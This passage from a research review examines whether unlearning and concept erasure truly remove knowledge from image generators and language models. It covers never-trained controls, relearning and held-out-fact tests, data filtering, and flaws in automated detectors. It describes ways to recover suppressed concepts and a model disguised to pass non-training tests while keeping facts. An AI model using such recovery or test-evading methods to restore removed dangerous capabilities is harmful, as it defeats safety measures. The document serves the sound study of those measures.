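For example, if the errors are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, subtracting the final error of 0.1 from each and adding the results gives 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.3. Tran and Woo aim to make this delay as long as possible. But an edited model with a longer delay than a never-trained one may just be damaged.

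### A generator trained on photographs

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built a control for artistic styles, a generator meant to be trained without art. They trained this model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, on 9.11 million captioned photographs. To filter out art, they removed pictures whose captions mentioned it, then pictures that CLIP scored as similar to art terms. Because CLIP learned from pictures and might know what paintings look like, they used a text encoder trained only on text instead.

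To check the filter, one of the researchers looked through 10,000 of the remaining pictures and found no paintings, though 71 contained other art or design, such as sculptures and logos. That result is still consistent with up to about 2,700 paintings in the whole collection. By comparison, Ren and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on more than 191 million pictures containing art.

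They then taught the generator the styles of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings for each. The training adjusted a small set of added weights for 1,000 steps, with this objective:

L = ‖ε_new(xₜ, c*) − ε‖² + w · ‖ε_new(xₜ, c) − ε_old(xₜ, c)‖²

The prompt c describes the scene in a painting, and c* is the same prompt with "in the style of V* art" at the end. The first term trains the model to denoise the painting when the prompt contains that phrase. The second keeps the model's predictions unchanged when the phrase is absent, and w sets the balance between the two terms. In restyling existing pictures, an automatic style score rose from 0.14 without the second term to 0.29 with w = 50. So a model never trained on a style can appear to learn it slowly or quickly depending on the method.

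In a study with 42 participants, 76.2 percent preferred the photograph-trained generator's version of a style to that of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The photograph-trained generator had an unfair advantage in this comparison because it had just trained on the artist's paintings, while Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name. Against Stable Diffusion with StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference picture without training, participants chose the photograph-trained generator 31.5 percent of the time. In the most useful comparison, both models received the same kind of training on the same paintings and then restyled existing pictures. Participants rated the two about equally, so Stable Diffusion's earlier training on millions of works of art gave it little advantage in the end result.

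This weakens the evidence from retraining an edited generator on an artist's paintings. Liu and Zhang restored styles with DreamBooth after ESD, but a generator trained without any paintings might have done just as well. It might have taken longer, though, since Ren and colleagues compared the models after training, not the number of steps they needed. In the plot-twist experiment by Jain and colleagues (2023), the advantage of having once learned to write twists had also disappeared by the end of a long retraining.

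When Ren and colleagues used textual inversion, however, they found a vector that produced Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion but none in the photograph-trained model. StyleAligned also worked much less well on the photograph-trained model, with a style score of 0.22 compared with 0.47 on Stable Diffusion. Both methods seem to need a model that has already learned something about art, so success with them is better evidence of suppression than success with fine-tuning.

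However, the textual inversion check covers only one artist, and its evidence is a set of example pictures. The two generators also have different text encoders, which could affect what a learned vector can do. A result about Van Gogh also doesn't establish what would happen with churches, because a generator trained on pictures of towers, arched windows and stone walls might well contain a vector that combines them into a church.

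Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, found a similar difference between methods when CLIP classifies pictures. They used unlearning to remove the classes in seven test collections from CLIP, then tried to reteach them with 1 to 16 examples per class. CoOp, a method that learns prompt vectors, averaged 71.4 percent accuracy with the original CLIP and 15.3 percent after unlearning. Even with 16 examples, it reached only 22.0 percent after unlearning. Their own method, which also adds trainable parameters near the output, reached 76.9 percent with the same number of examples.

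Much of what looked like learning from a few examples therefore came from knowledge CLIP already had. As a check, Kravets and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch without some classes, and they report a similar trend. The check matters because they used SSD, an unlearning method. *Erased, but Not Gone* found that in class unlearning, SSD could look successful from a network's outputs while the internal representations still differed substantially from those of retrained networks.

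### Removing unsafe images from the training data

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) removed unsafe images, a much less uniform category than the whole kind of picture missing from the photograph-trained generator. They trained the same text-to-image model on collections with different shares of unsafe images. A safety classifier had flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million original training pictures, or 1.2 percent, in categories such as violence, nudity and hate. They then gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to bring out unsafe content.

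The table shows the percentage of generated pictures that the classifier judged unsafe, for three text encoders.

| Text encoder | Original data | All flagged images removed |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 20.6 | 16.6 |
| CLIP | 18.5 | 14.7 |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0 | 9.6 |

With the default encoder, T5-Gemma, removing every flagged image lowered the rate by only about a fifth. Switching to SafeCLIP as well lowered it to 9.6 percent. But SafeCLIP's developers made it through unlearning, by training CLIP to weaken its representation of unsafe content. The 9.6 percent is therefore not the rate for a system that never learned about such content, and some of the reduction may be suppression inside the text encoder.

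Nearly all of the unsafe pictures came from prompts designed to produce them. On ordinary prompts, about 1 percent of each model's pictures were unsafe, whatever its training data. The measured rate also depended on the detector, with four safety classifiers giving overall rates between 9.2 and 19.3 percent for the fully filtered model.

A model can therefore produce a substantial share of "unsafe" pictures even if none of its training images were flagged. If someone erased unsafe content from the original model and 16 percent of its pictures were still unsafe, that rate alone would not be evidence that the capability survived, since the filtered model does the same. The filtered model is an imperfect control, though, because the classifier must have missed some unsafe pictures and the text encoder had already learned from other data. Pretrained vision networks also guided the generator's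 training and could have passed on some of their visual knowledge.

Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 20,000 steps on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none of which the classifier had flagged. The fully filtered model's rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, higher than the 20.6 percent of the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. They suggest the model may simply have become better at producing realistic pictures. In a test of concept resurgence, the same increase might look like the return of an erased capability. Better general quality is a much less plausible explanation when the concept is one person's face.

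### Removing specialised facts

Filtering worked much better in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues wanted language models that lacked a specialised body of biological knowledge, and they used a fairly harmless benchmark as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of other subjects.

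The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant throughout. The researchers report that knowledge that other methods had suppressed after pretraining usually came back within several hundred steps, so the filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long. These results give an indication of how slowly a model learns when it starts with little of the knowledge, which most relearning tests lack.

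Training on unrelated text also affected the models differently. Circuit breaking, one of the comparison methods, trains small add-on weights to scramble a model's activations on an unwanted topic. Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is what one would expect if unrelated training can restore access to knowledge but can't create it.

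When a passage in the prompt supplied the answer, the order reversed. The filtered models did well, while models with circuit breaking often still failed. The circuit-broken models had the knowledge in their weights, but the method also stopped them from using the passage. Someone who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that circuit breaking had removed more knowledge than filtering had.

Multiple-choice scores need care. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gave 46 percent accuracy on the original benchmark, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four answers. So they removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a test that scores each possible answer separately. Changing the filtered models' internal activations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test but not on the test that scored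 answers separately. The researchers suspect that the intervention taught the models to guess better.

Training on false information had a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned some models on deliberately incorrect rewrites of the biology texts, hoping to make the facts harder to relearn, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. False texts shouldn't teach correct facts, so at least some of the gain probably came from familiarity with biological language and with patterns in the answers. A similar gain in an unlearned model could easily be mistaken for recovery.

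The 10,000 steps of retraining are a limited test. The retraining text amounted to less than 0.06 percent of the text used to train the models, which O'Brien and colleagues say isn't very much in absolute terms. Someone with more data or a better training method might succeed.

### Combinations and facts

Filtering may have worked better in *Deep Ignorance* because a model can't easily derive a specialised fact from other things it has learned. For example, if a filter removes every document that gives the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, a model may still know a lot about Spain and about kings, but it can only narrow down the possible dates.

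Many pictures, such as one of a unicorn, combine parts that a model can learn separately. A generator might therefore draw a cat riding a bicycle even if a filter had removed every such picture from its training data. Pairing 100 objects with 50 activities gives 5,000 combinations, and the training data need not show all of them.

Friedrich and colleagues found differences between categories that fit this explanation. Across their models, nudity and sexual content correlated most strongly with the share of unsafe training images (rank correlation 0.96), while hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation. They suggest that some categories require knowledge of what particular things look like, while others depend more on context, which a text encoder can supply.

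The difference also depends on what is filtered, not only on whether the model produces pictures or text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which filtering toxic or harmful text did not reliably make language models safer, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. They propose that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. A language model can learn the words and grammar of an insult from harmless text. A particular person's face is much like precise knowledge, because an image generator can't learn it from portraits of other people.

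### Testing facts that the retraining left out

Training a control from scratch is often too expensive. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) identifies the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with relearning time and proposes a test that doesn't depend on how fast the model learns. After a model has unlearned a set of independent facts, the tester retrains it on some of them and asks about the others. If its answers improve, the retraining can't have taught it those facts.

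They define complete removal by

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct answer to a question. The formula means that the weights after unlearning share zero mutual information with the answer. In the paper's example, nobody should be able to tell from those weights whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the correct year, or in 1949.

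Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so the retraining test serves as an approximation. Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its pretraining: dates of 20th-century events, questions from a general knowledge benchmark, and a filtered set of questions on biology and cybersecurity. They divided each set into five parts of 157 facts, retrained the unlearned model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. They report recovery as

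recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The original model gets the same retraining, so the ratio accounts for general improvement in answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers tested three unlearning methods at strengths that lowered other abilities by at most 5 percent. The first combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on material to keep, the second disrupted the model's internal activations on the unwanted topic, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with all three methods.

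The ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four answers gives 25 percent accuracy. Suppose the original model scores 60 percent and the unlearned one recovers to 52.8 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing leaves 35 points for the original model and 27.8 for the unlearned one, which lowers the recovery rate to 79 percent. Unlearning would still have hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

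The researchers also taught the model invented birthdays for invented people, to be sure the facts were independent. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy after retraining on four of the five parts, not far above guessing. Two of the unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35 percent. If the original model scored 90 percent, a 35 percent recovery rate would mean an accuracy of 31.5 percent, almost the same as the other model's. By this test, those two methods may have removed most of the birthdays.

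Deeb and Roger think knowledge added by fine-tuning may be more superficial and easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Experiments that add facts by fine-tuning and then unlearn them could therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

The birthday experiment also shows that flawed data can easily produce a misleading result. In an earlier version, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information after those two methods. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers removed them, and most of the recovery disappeared.

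To check that the test can find hidden knowledge, the researchers built a model that certainly still contained the birthdays. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then hid them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35 percent, and retraining on other hidden birthdays quickly raised it to 83 percent. But the test works only if a shared mechanism at least partly hides the facts. If training hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some might not reveal the rest.

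The test also needs facts that can't be inferred from one another. To get such a set for biology and cybersecurity, the researchers reduced 3,260 questions to 785. They consider a skill such as programming hard to divide into independent parts, because practice on some problems helps with others.

A tester could apply the same design to faces in an image generator by erasing 100 celebrities, retraining the generator on pictures of 80 of them labeled with their own names, and prompting it for the other 20. The training pictures wouldn't show those 20 faces, but retraining on them might undo a change that affects all the erased names. If the generator still didn't produce the 20 faces, the result would be harder to interpret, since an edit like UCE might redirect each name separately.

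### Old accuracy without the old pictures

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used both remedies in image classifiers. The networks had to unlearn particular training pictures, not a whole class. After unlearning, they classified about 50 percent of those pictures correctly. Fine-tuning on only the remaining training pictures raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100 percent.

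As a control, *From Dormant to Deleted* used a network trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures. Its accuracy on them stayed at 50 percent, so the kept pictures alone do not teach a network to recognise the forgotten ones. The unlearned networks matched the control before retraining but differed sharply from it afterwards. This is strong evidence of suppression, although remembering individual pictures is different from knowing what a church looks like.

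The 50 percent also shows why zero is the wrong target for some kinds of unlearning, since networks generalise. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) likewise found that classifiers retrained without certain pictures often still classified them fairly accurately. Its own method reduced accuracy on the forgotten training pictures to zero, which may be useful but means suppressing answers that a network never trained on those pictures would get right.

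Siddiqui and colleagues found two properties of the weights that predicted resistance to relearning. One was the distance between the original and the unlearned weights. The other was whether a network performs well all along the straight line between them:

θ(s) = (1 − s) · θ_original + s · θ_unlearned, for s from 0 to 1

If every network on this line works well, the edit has probably left the weights in the same broad region as before, and retraining can easily move them back. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that in language models, how far the weights move can be misleading on its own. A large change may mostly damage weights that the model needs for other things, while a small one may alter exactly the weights that matter for the forgotten material. The paper therefore measures whether the edit changes the weights that matter for the forgotten material and spares those needed for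 other things.

### Invented facts and a matched control

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* used both a never-trained control and wording that the unlearning had not covered. The researchers taught small language models two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep. They trained the control on the same sequence of text, leaving out only the facts to forget. They repeated this for 45 combinations of model and random starting point, producing 820 unlearned models.

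A common way to evaluate unlearning is to check whether an unlearned model matches the retrained control on the wording used in training. Models that passed this check often still showed the knowledge when the researchers reworded the facts. On average, their error on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats (natural-log units) below the never-learned level, so they gave the right words about 17 times (e^2.82) as much probability as they would have if they had never learned the facts.

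When the researchers retrained the control in the same way, its scores on individual facts typically shifted by less than 0.93 nats (a factor of about 2.5), much less than the average gap of 2.82 nats. But in the least stable of the five model families, the corresponding figure was 2.92 nats, so a difference as large as the average gap could be due to chance there.

The researchers then applied their own test for successful unlearning to the control. The test set fixed limits for damage to the other facts and for how well the model returned to its earlier state after relearning. The control passed the whole test in only 1 of 45 cases. Without this result, the researchers might have blamed the unlearning methods for failing a standard that almost no retrained model could meet.

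A simpler test compared each model's errors on the forgotten facts with its errors on other invented facts it had never seen. On separate models whose history was known, the test correctly rejected the model that still had the knowledge in all 45 cases and accepted the control in 44.

The test's ability to detect a difference depends heavily on the number of never-seen facts. With four forgotten and four never-seen facts, there are 70 ways to choose which four come out lowest, so even the clearest possible result has a 1 in 70 probability of arising by chance. When the researchers tested 20 models at once, the threshold was 1 in 400, so the test couldn't reject any of them. With 16 never-seen facts, there are 4,845 possibilities, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 unlearned models. The equivalent for an image generator would be to test the erased people or objects alongside many that never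 appeared in training.

The researchers also disguised a model that still had the facts. They lowered the scores of the correct answers by 10 just before the model converted scores into probabilities, which reduces the odds of each answer by a factor of about 22,000. Nothing inside the network had changed, yet in 12 of 45 cases the model passed every test that didn't involve further training.

### Image results without a control

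The best-known recovery tests in image generators didn't include a comparable generator that had never learned the concept. The table lists what each test supplied and the closest thing it had to a control.

| Test | What the tester supplied | Closest thing to a never-trained control |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors (Pham and colleagues; Lu and colleagues) | A vector fitted to pictures of the concept | Ren and colleagues tried Van Gogh on a different generator |
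| Inverted noise (Rusanovsky and colleagues; Xiang and colleagues) | Noise calculated from the target picture | Rusanovsky and colleagues compared it with noise for other pictures |
| DreamBooth and the reversed objective (Liu and Zhang) | A few pictures, or a target that adds the concept | None |
| LURE (Sun and colleagues) | Three pictures of each object and a filter for the outputs | None |
| CSR (Tae and colleagues) | 40 pictures and the original model's predictions | The same training with unrelated pictures |
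| ReFlux (Jiang and colleagues) | A reversed objective and stronger attention to the erased word | A comparison without the attention term |

SAE-Audit also lacks such a control. *UNO* included a retrained control, and its mixed results are a reason to run one for each concept.

The missing control matters most for inverted noise and training on the concept, which supply the most information about the concept, and least for extra randomness and training on unrelated portraits, which supply very little.

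Training a control for a full-size generator takes a lot of compute but is feasible. Blank Canvas Diffusion took 11,432 GPU-hours to train, about a thirteenth of the 150,000 that Ren and colleagues give for Stable Diffusion 1.4. One generator trained only on photographs could serve as a control for every painter in the erasure studies, although a close comparison would require the same architecture and text encoder as the edited model. Churches would require another generator, trained without images of them. Controls for small models need much less compute. Yuan and colleagues erased the ten classes of CIFAR-10 one at a time, and controls for all ten would take only ten more training runs.

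## Whether images are easier to judge than text

Every recovery rate depends on a person or a program judging whether a picture contains the concept. The argument for using image generators as test cases assumes that this is easier to judge in pictures than in text.

Images are easier to judge than text for many concepts, such as churches. People can also notice a partial recovery, such as a pale building with a pointed roof but no windows. They can check an image before the generator has finished it, because subtracting the predicted noise at any step gives an estimate of the final image. Lu and colleagues displayed such estimates beside the results of their completion test, so readers can compare what the edited model received with what it produced.

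But researchers can't look at every picture when a single probe produces 24 for each prompt. Software detectors do most of the judging, so whether images are easier to judge than text depends on how well the detectors agree with people.

### CLIP scores and classifiers

A CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a phrase. CLIP turns the picture into a vector u and the phrase into a vector v, and the score is usually 100 times the cosine of the angle between them:

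score = 100 · (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the score is 100 × 24 / 25 = 96. Real scores are much lower. Lu and colleagues compared each picture with a phrase such as "a picture of a garbage truck". Edited models averaged between 28.8 and 31.2 for unrelated concepts and between 19.6 and 24.3 for the erased concept, depending on the erasure method. So only about ten points separate a good match from a picture of something else, and a barn may score fairly well as a church.

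CLIP scores and classifiers can rank the same methods differently. On the ordinary prompt, gradient ascent had the highest CLIP score of the seven methods, which suggests the least thorough erasure, but the classifier detected the concept in only 0.6 percent of its pictures. Gradient ascent tends to replace a concept with something similar, which could explain both results. Under adversarial prompts, RECE and ESD-u had almost the same CLIP score (27.9 and 27.8), but the classifier detected the concept in 7.2 percent of RECE's pictures and 16.6 percent of ESD-u's.

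A standard classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels that it learned from photographs. *TILDE* (2026), which presents another erasure method, reports that such classifiers often mislabel generated pictures that people recognise easily, partly because the lighting and backgrounds can be unnaturally smooth. The researchers instead asked a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures) a yes-or-no question, and found that its answers agreed better with their own inspection.

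*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, checked three classifiers against manual labels. The classifiers did well on ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures but much worse on pictures from erased models, which matter most here. A detector validated on the original generator may therefore be unreliable on the edited one.

Studies also set different cutoffs. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts an artist's style as present if the artist is among a classifier's top ten guesses, whereas Tae and colleagues required the top three. A picture for which Van Gogh is the fifth guess would count as a recovery under the first cutoff and a successful erasure under the second. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) points out that even with a single cutoff, pictures that get similar predictions can differ in how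 much of the concept people see in them.

### Cat fur without a cat

A detector can respond to part of a concept. In some of the failures of SAE-Audit, the probe that injects features from the original model, Shi and colleagues found cat fur filling the frame, or a single eye and a nose at the edge, but no cat. The detector's cat score rose from 0 to between 0.1 and 0.2, which was below the 0.25 cutoff for a recovery. With a cutoff of 0.1, these pictures would have counted as recoveries.

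A strict cutoff doesn't always help. Even at a cutoff of 0.6, the detector found bicycles in nearly all of the pictures filled with repeated bicycle frames. But a person detector found the person from the prompt in only 1 percent of them, compared with at least 99 percent before the intervention.

Styles are even easier to confuse with their surface features. Of the four styles, SAE-Audit recovered only that of Georges Seurat, who painted in small dots of colour, a technique called pointillism. The detector chose among 40 artists and five generic labels. When Shi and colleagues added the label "a pointillist painting" and rescored the stored pictures, the recovery rate fell from 94 to 19 percent after ESD-x and from 78 to 22 percent after UCE. The rate for the original model's pictures fell much less, from 88 to 75 percent in the first case and not at all in the second. Most of the apparent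 recoveries therefore had Seurat's dots but little else that identified him.

The new label is an imperfect correction, though. A more specific label, which mentioned small dots of pure colour, reduced the original model's rate to between 50 and 56 percent. So the measured rate depends on which alternative labels the researchers give the detector.

Shi and colleagues found a cruder error when they ran the noise-based probe. Some settings produced completely black pictures, which a CLIP-based classifier scored above the cutoff. A person would have rejected them immediately. The researchers then added a rule that scores nearly uniform pictures as zero.

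### Detectors compared with people

Detectors can also miss concepts that people recognise. In the fresh test of SAE-Audit on cats erased with UCE, Shi and colleagues used six new scenes and kept all 48 cases, including those where the original model might not draw a recognisable cat.

Separately, three people rated 20 pictures from each condition. They judged whether the cat was recognisable, whether the other things and the setting matched the prompt, and whether the scene was arranged as described. The last column gives the number of pictures that at least two raters approved on all three criteria.

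| Condition | Detector found a cat (of 48) | People recognised a cat (of 20) | People approved the whole picture (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 18 | 16 |
| Edited model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Edited model, random features | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Edited model, selected features | 7 | 12 | 10 |

The detector's results and the raters' judgments both favour the selected features. If the features made no difference and the pictures were independent, the chance that all seven detections would fall in the selected group rather than the random one would be below 1 percent. But the size of the effect differs between the two measures, since the probe worked in 15 percent of cases by the detector's count, while the raters saw a cat in 60 percent.

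Some of this gap comes from the detector's low sensitivity. If a detector finds a share s of the real cats and wrongly reports cats in a share f of the other pictures, its measured rate m is related to the true rate p by

m = s · p + f · (1 − p)

Suppose f is zero and the original model drew a cat 90 percent of the time, as the raters' count of 18 out of 20 suggests. The detector found a cat in 21 of 48 images, or 44 percent, so its sensitivity s is 0.44 / 0.90, or about 0.49. Dividing the 15 percent by s gives a true recovery rate of about 30 percent, which is still only half the rate the raters saw.

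The two sets of pictures may differ, and 20 is a small sample. But the remaining gap is to be expected if the detector misses recovered cats more often than ordinary ones, which would fit Wei and colleagues' finding about erased models. Unlike the error with Seurat's dots, which makes a partial recovery look complete, this error makes suppression look like removal.

A pilot test on FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of Flux, gave a weaker result. Shi and colleagues erased the English springer spaniel, using a different erasure method, and counted a picture as positive if a classifier gave the breed a score of at least 0.20. The original model produced 26 positives out of 48, and the edited model produced 6. Intervening with the selected features raised the count to 11, compared with 8 for random features. The average score also rose more with the selected features, but a difference of three pictures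 could easily be chance. The six positives before the intervention could be spaniels that survived the erasure or other dogs that the classifier mistook for spaniels.

### Mostly the original picture

An accurate detector can still measure the wrong thing. In Lu and colleagues' inpainting test, the classifiers evaluated the whole picture instead of only the filled hole. The hole measured 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 image, or 19 percent of the area. The rest came from a picture that the unedited model had made.

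This explains why the classification rate stayed above 60 percent for every method and varied by only about seven points between methods, compared with about 70 points with learned vectors. The CLIP scores for the hole alone avoid this problem, but the input is then only a patch of wall or roof, without the outline of a building.

### The best of 24 pictures

Picking the best of many pictures can also inflate the scores from Lu and colleagues' noise-based probe. The probe generated 24 pictures per prompt, using six noise levels with four scaling factors each, and kept the one with the highest CLIP score for the concept. The highest of 24 normally distributed scores is on average almost two standard deviations above the mean. If scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 2 points, picking the best picture raises the score by about 4 points even if the extra noise has no effect.

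With a standard sampler, pictures from ESD-x models had an average CLIP score of 26.4. The preprint gives two different averages for the probe, 28.0 and 30.6, so the score rose by either about 1.6 or 4.2 points. Selection could account for nearly all of either rise. The classification rate is better evidence because it comes from a separate classifier, but CLIP's choice of the most church-like picture raises that rate too.

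In Shi and colleagues' tests, keeping the best of 24 pictures raised the noise-based probe's success rate from 4 to 39 percent. Some of the increase is genuine, because a model that occasionally draws a church still has some ability to draw one. But repeated attempts also multiply a detector's mistakes. If a detector wrongly accepts 2 percent of pictures, and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one picture in 38 percent of sets of 24:

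1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.38

A fair comparison would give a never-trained control the same 24 attempts and the same detector.

### Which concepts people can see

The church is a favourable example. Lu and colleagues' objects also include a tench and an English springer spaniel, and many people couldn't tell a tench from a carp. An expert is needed to judge pictures of such concepts, as one might be for a paragraph, although the expert can judge a picture faster.

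People can easily judge faces they know, but a detector's accuracy also depends on the generator. Wei and colleagues began with a random sample of 300 celebrities, removed those whom Stable Diffusion couldn't draw reliably, and selected 50 of the rest. Without this filtering, a missing face could mean that the generator had never learned it well. Styles have less clear boundaries than faces. People can easily see thick brushstrokes, but they may disagree about whether the picture looks like a Van Gogh or only like an oil painting.

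Violence and hate depend on context, and a yes-or-no detector may miss what happened to the rest of the picture. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore uses a vision-language model to sort pictures into four groups: safe, partly harmful, fully harmful and not relevant to the prompt's subject. When RECE erased depictions of illegal activity, the share of fully harmful pictures fell from 65.0 to 1.7 percent, but the share of irrelevant pictures rose from 3.3 to 85.0 percent. The edit may have damaged the model's ability to draw the whole subject.

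Automated judges of harm are also less reliable than a person deciding whether a picture shows a church. In the same study, 20 people cast 1,662 votes, and the automated judge matched the majority on 83.7 percent of pictures in the sexual content category. The four safety classifiers in *No Safe Dose* differed on what counts as unsafe.

Some relationships are easier to judge from a picture than others. People can easily see whether a cat is on a sofa, and Shi and colleagues' raters approved the arrangement of the scene in 16 or 17 of 20 pictures in every condition. But a still picture of a dog behind a cat may not show whether the dog is chasing the cat or following it. Lu and colleagues excluded verbs, relationships and abstract ideas such as violence from their study.

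### Judging text

Some text is easier to score than any picture. If the correct answer is a year or a multiple-choice option, a program can check a response against it without a classifier. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used a program to extract the final answers to school science questions, yes-or-no questions and mathematics problems and compare them with the correct ones. They note that small differences in format can still make a model look worse than it is.

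A test can be scored exactly and still not measure knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* showed this when the strategy of always picking the longest answer succeeded. A multiple-choice score also hides partial knowledge, which a picture often shows. For example, one of SAE-Audit's failures was a picture of a white animal with the ears and cheek marks of the cartoon character Pikachu, but not the yellow coat. When a language model chooses the wrong letter, a tester can find out whether it was close to choosing the right one only by examining the probabilities it assigned to each answer.

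Open-ended answers are harder to evaluate because they require judgment. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small language models on five harmless datasets and then asked them 1,840 questions that called for a refusal or a careful answer. They used Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, to judge the responses.

Two of the datasets require very short answers, a letter for each science question and "true" or "false" for each reading question. Some models trained on them began to answer everything this way, including the safety questions. A single letter contains no harmful instructions, but Llama Guard labelled many of these responses unsafe. For the version of Qwen-4B that scored best on the science questions, the harm rate measured by Llama Guard rose from 27.0 percent before fine-tuning to 48.7 percent after. Incoherent answers probably account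 for much of the increase.

To detect incoherence, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means GPT-2 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Versions of Qwen-4B with higher perplexity tended to have higher harm rates. The researchers conclude that Llama Guard was counting a lack of capability as a lack of safety, and they recommend always reporting perplexity beside safety scores.

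This error matters for unlearning, which can leave a model unable to write sensible text. If an automated judge labels the broken answers unsafe, a damaged model may seem to have kept dangerous knowledge. Counting the black pictures as recoveries is the same kind of error. A person would notice either problem at once, so the failure comes from automated judging and isn't specific to text.

Judgments can conflict even when the answers are coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard with a judge that checks whether the model complied with the request. For the smallest model, the harm rate measured with Llama Guard fell during some training runs while the compliance rate measured with the other judge rose. Results also depended on the choice of questions, as Llama-8B fine-tuned on mathematics looked safer than the original on one set and less safe on another.

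Images are easier to judge than text only in some comparisons. A picture of a church is easier to judge than an essay on church architecture, but a written answer that gives a date is easier to score than a picture. Harmfulness is difficult to judge in both images and text.

### Seeing a church and knowing where it came from

With a perfect detector, a tester could establish whether a picture contains a church, but the picture alone wouldn't show whether the church came from the edited model's weights or from what the tester supplied.

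When an image generator is asked for a church and draws a picture without one, the result is just as hard to interpret as a missing answer in text, because the model may still be able to draw churches. Shi and colleagues write that a failure of their probe at one site in the network is "never a certificate that the concept is gone". Other interventions brought back concepts that their probe could not.

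Readers can more easily tell whether a picture's content came from the model or the input when the input is a description in words. Wei and colleagues tested edited models with prompts that describe a concept without naming it, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". Anyone reading this prompt can see that it contains very little about what a dog looks like, so if a model with dogs erased still draws one, the model must have kept most of that knowledge.

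But the description makes failures harder to judge. A wagging tail and a playful manner could also describe another animal, so a model that draws a fox may have lost the ability to draw dogs or may have interpreted the prompt differently. Wei and colleagues had people check that the descriptions pointed to the intended concepts, so this test of an image generator depends partly on how people understand text.

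## Whether findings about image generators apply to language models

Researchers who study image generators edited to stop producing churches must argue by analogy to apply their findings to language models. The argument assumes that the edit leaves the capability in the image generator, that similar training changes a language model in a similar way, and that no difference between the two systems undermines the comparison. If these assumptions hold, the language model has probably kept its capability too.

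Applying findings about image generators to language models requires stronger assumptions for some conclusions than for others. Few assumptions are needed to conclude that an edit *can* pass every test with ordinary prompts and still leave the capability in place, because one clear case in any neural network makes this worth checking in others. Concluding that one erasure method is more thorough than another requires the methods to rank in the same order in both systems. Concluding that recovery within 50 steps means suppression requires the same threshold to apply to both, which is much less likely.

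### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the main difficulty the extrapolator's circle. To know that a model organism resembles its target in the relevant respects, a researcher must already know a good deal about the target, and so might not need the model. Similarly, showing that erasure works the same way in Stable Diffusion and in a chatbot seems to require finding out how it works in the chatbot, which was the original question.

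Steel's solution is to compare the two systems only at the stages where they are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly affects mice. To decide which animal is the better guide to humans, a toxicologist may only need to compare how the liver processes the poison in all three species, since rats and mice differ there. The toxicologist doesn't need to know the whole course of the disease in people.

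Image generators and language models can be compared at three stages: how safety training changes the weights, how a prompt activates what the model has learned, and how the model turns this into an output. They look most alike at the first stage.

The circle is also less of a problem here than in medicine. AI researchers can run the same tests on any language model whose weights are public, whereas toxicologists can't expose people to suspected carcinogens to check a result from rats. Researchers can therefore treat a result from image generators as a hypothesis and check it in a few language models. The problem remains for the largest commercial models, which outsiders can't retrain. For those, a finding has to carry over from image generators to small language models and then to large ones, and the second step may be as doubtful as the first.

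### What the two kinds of model share

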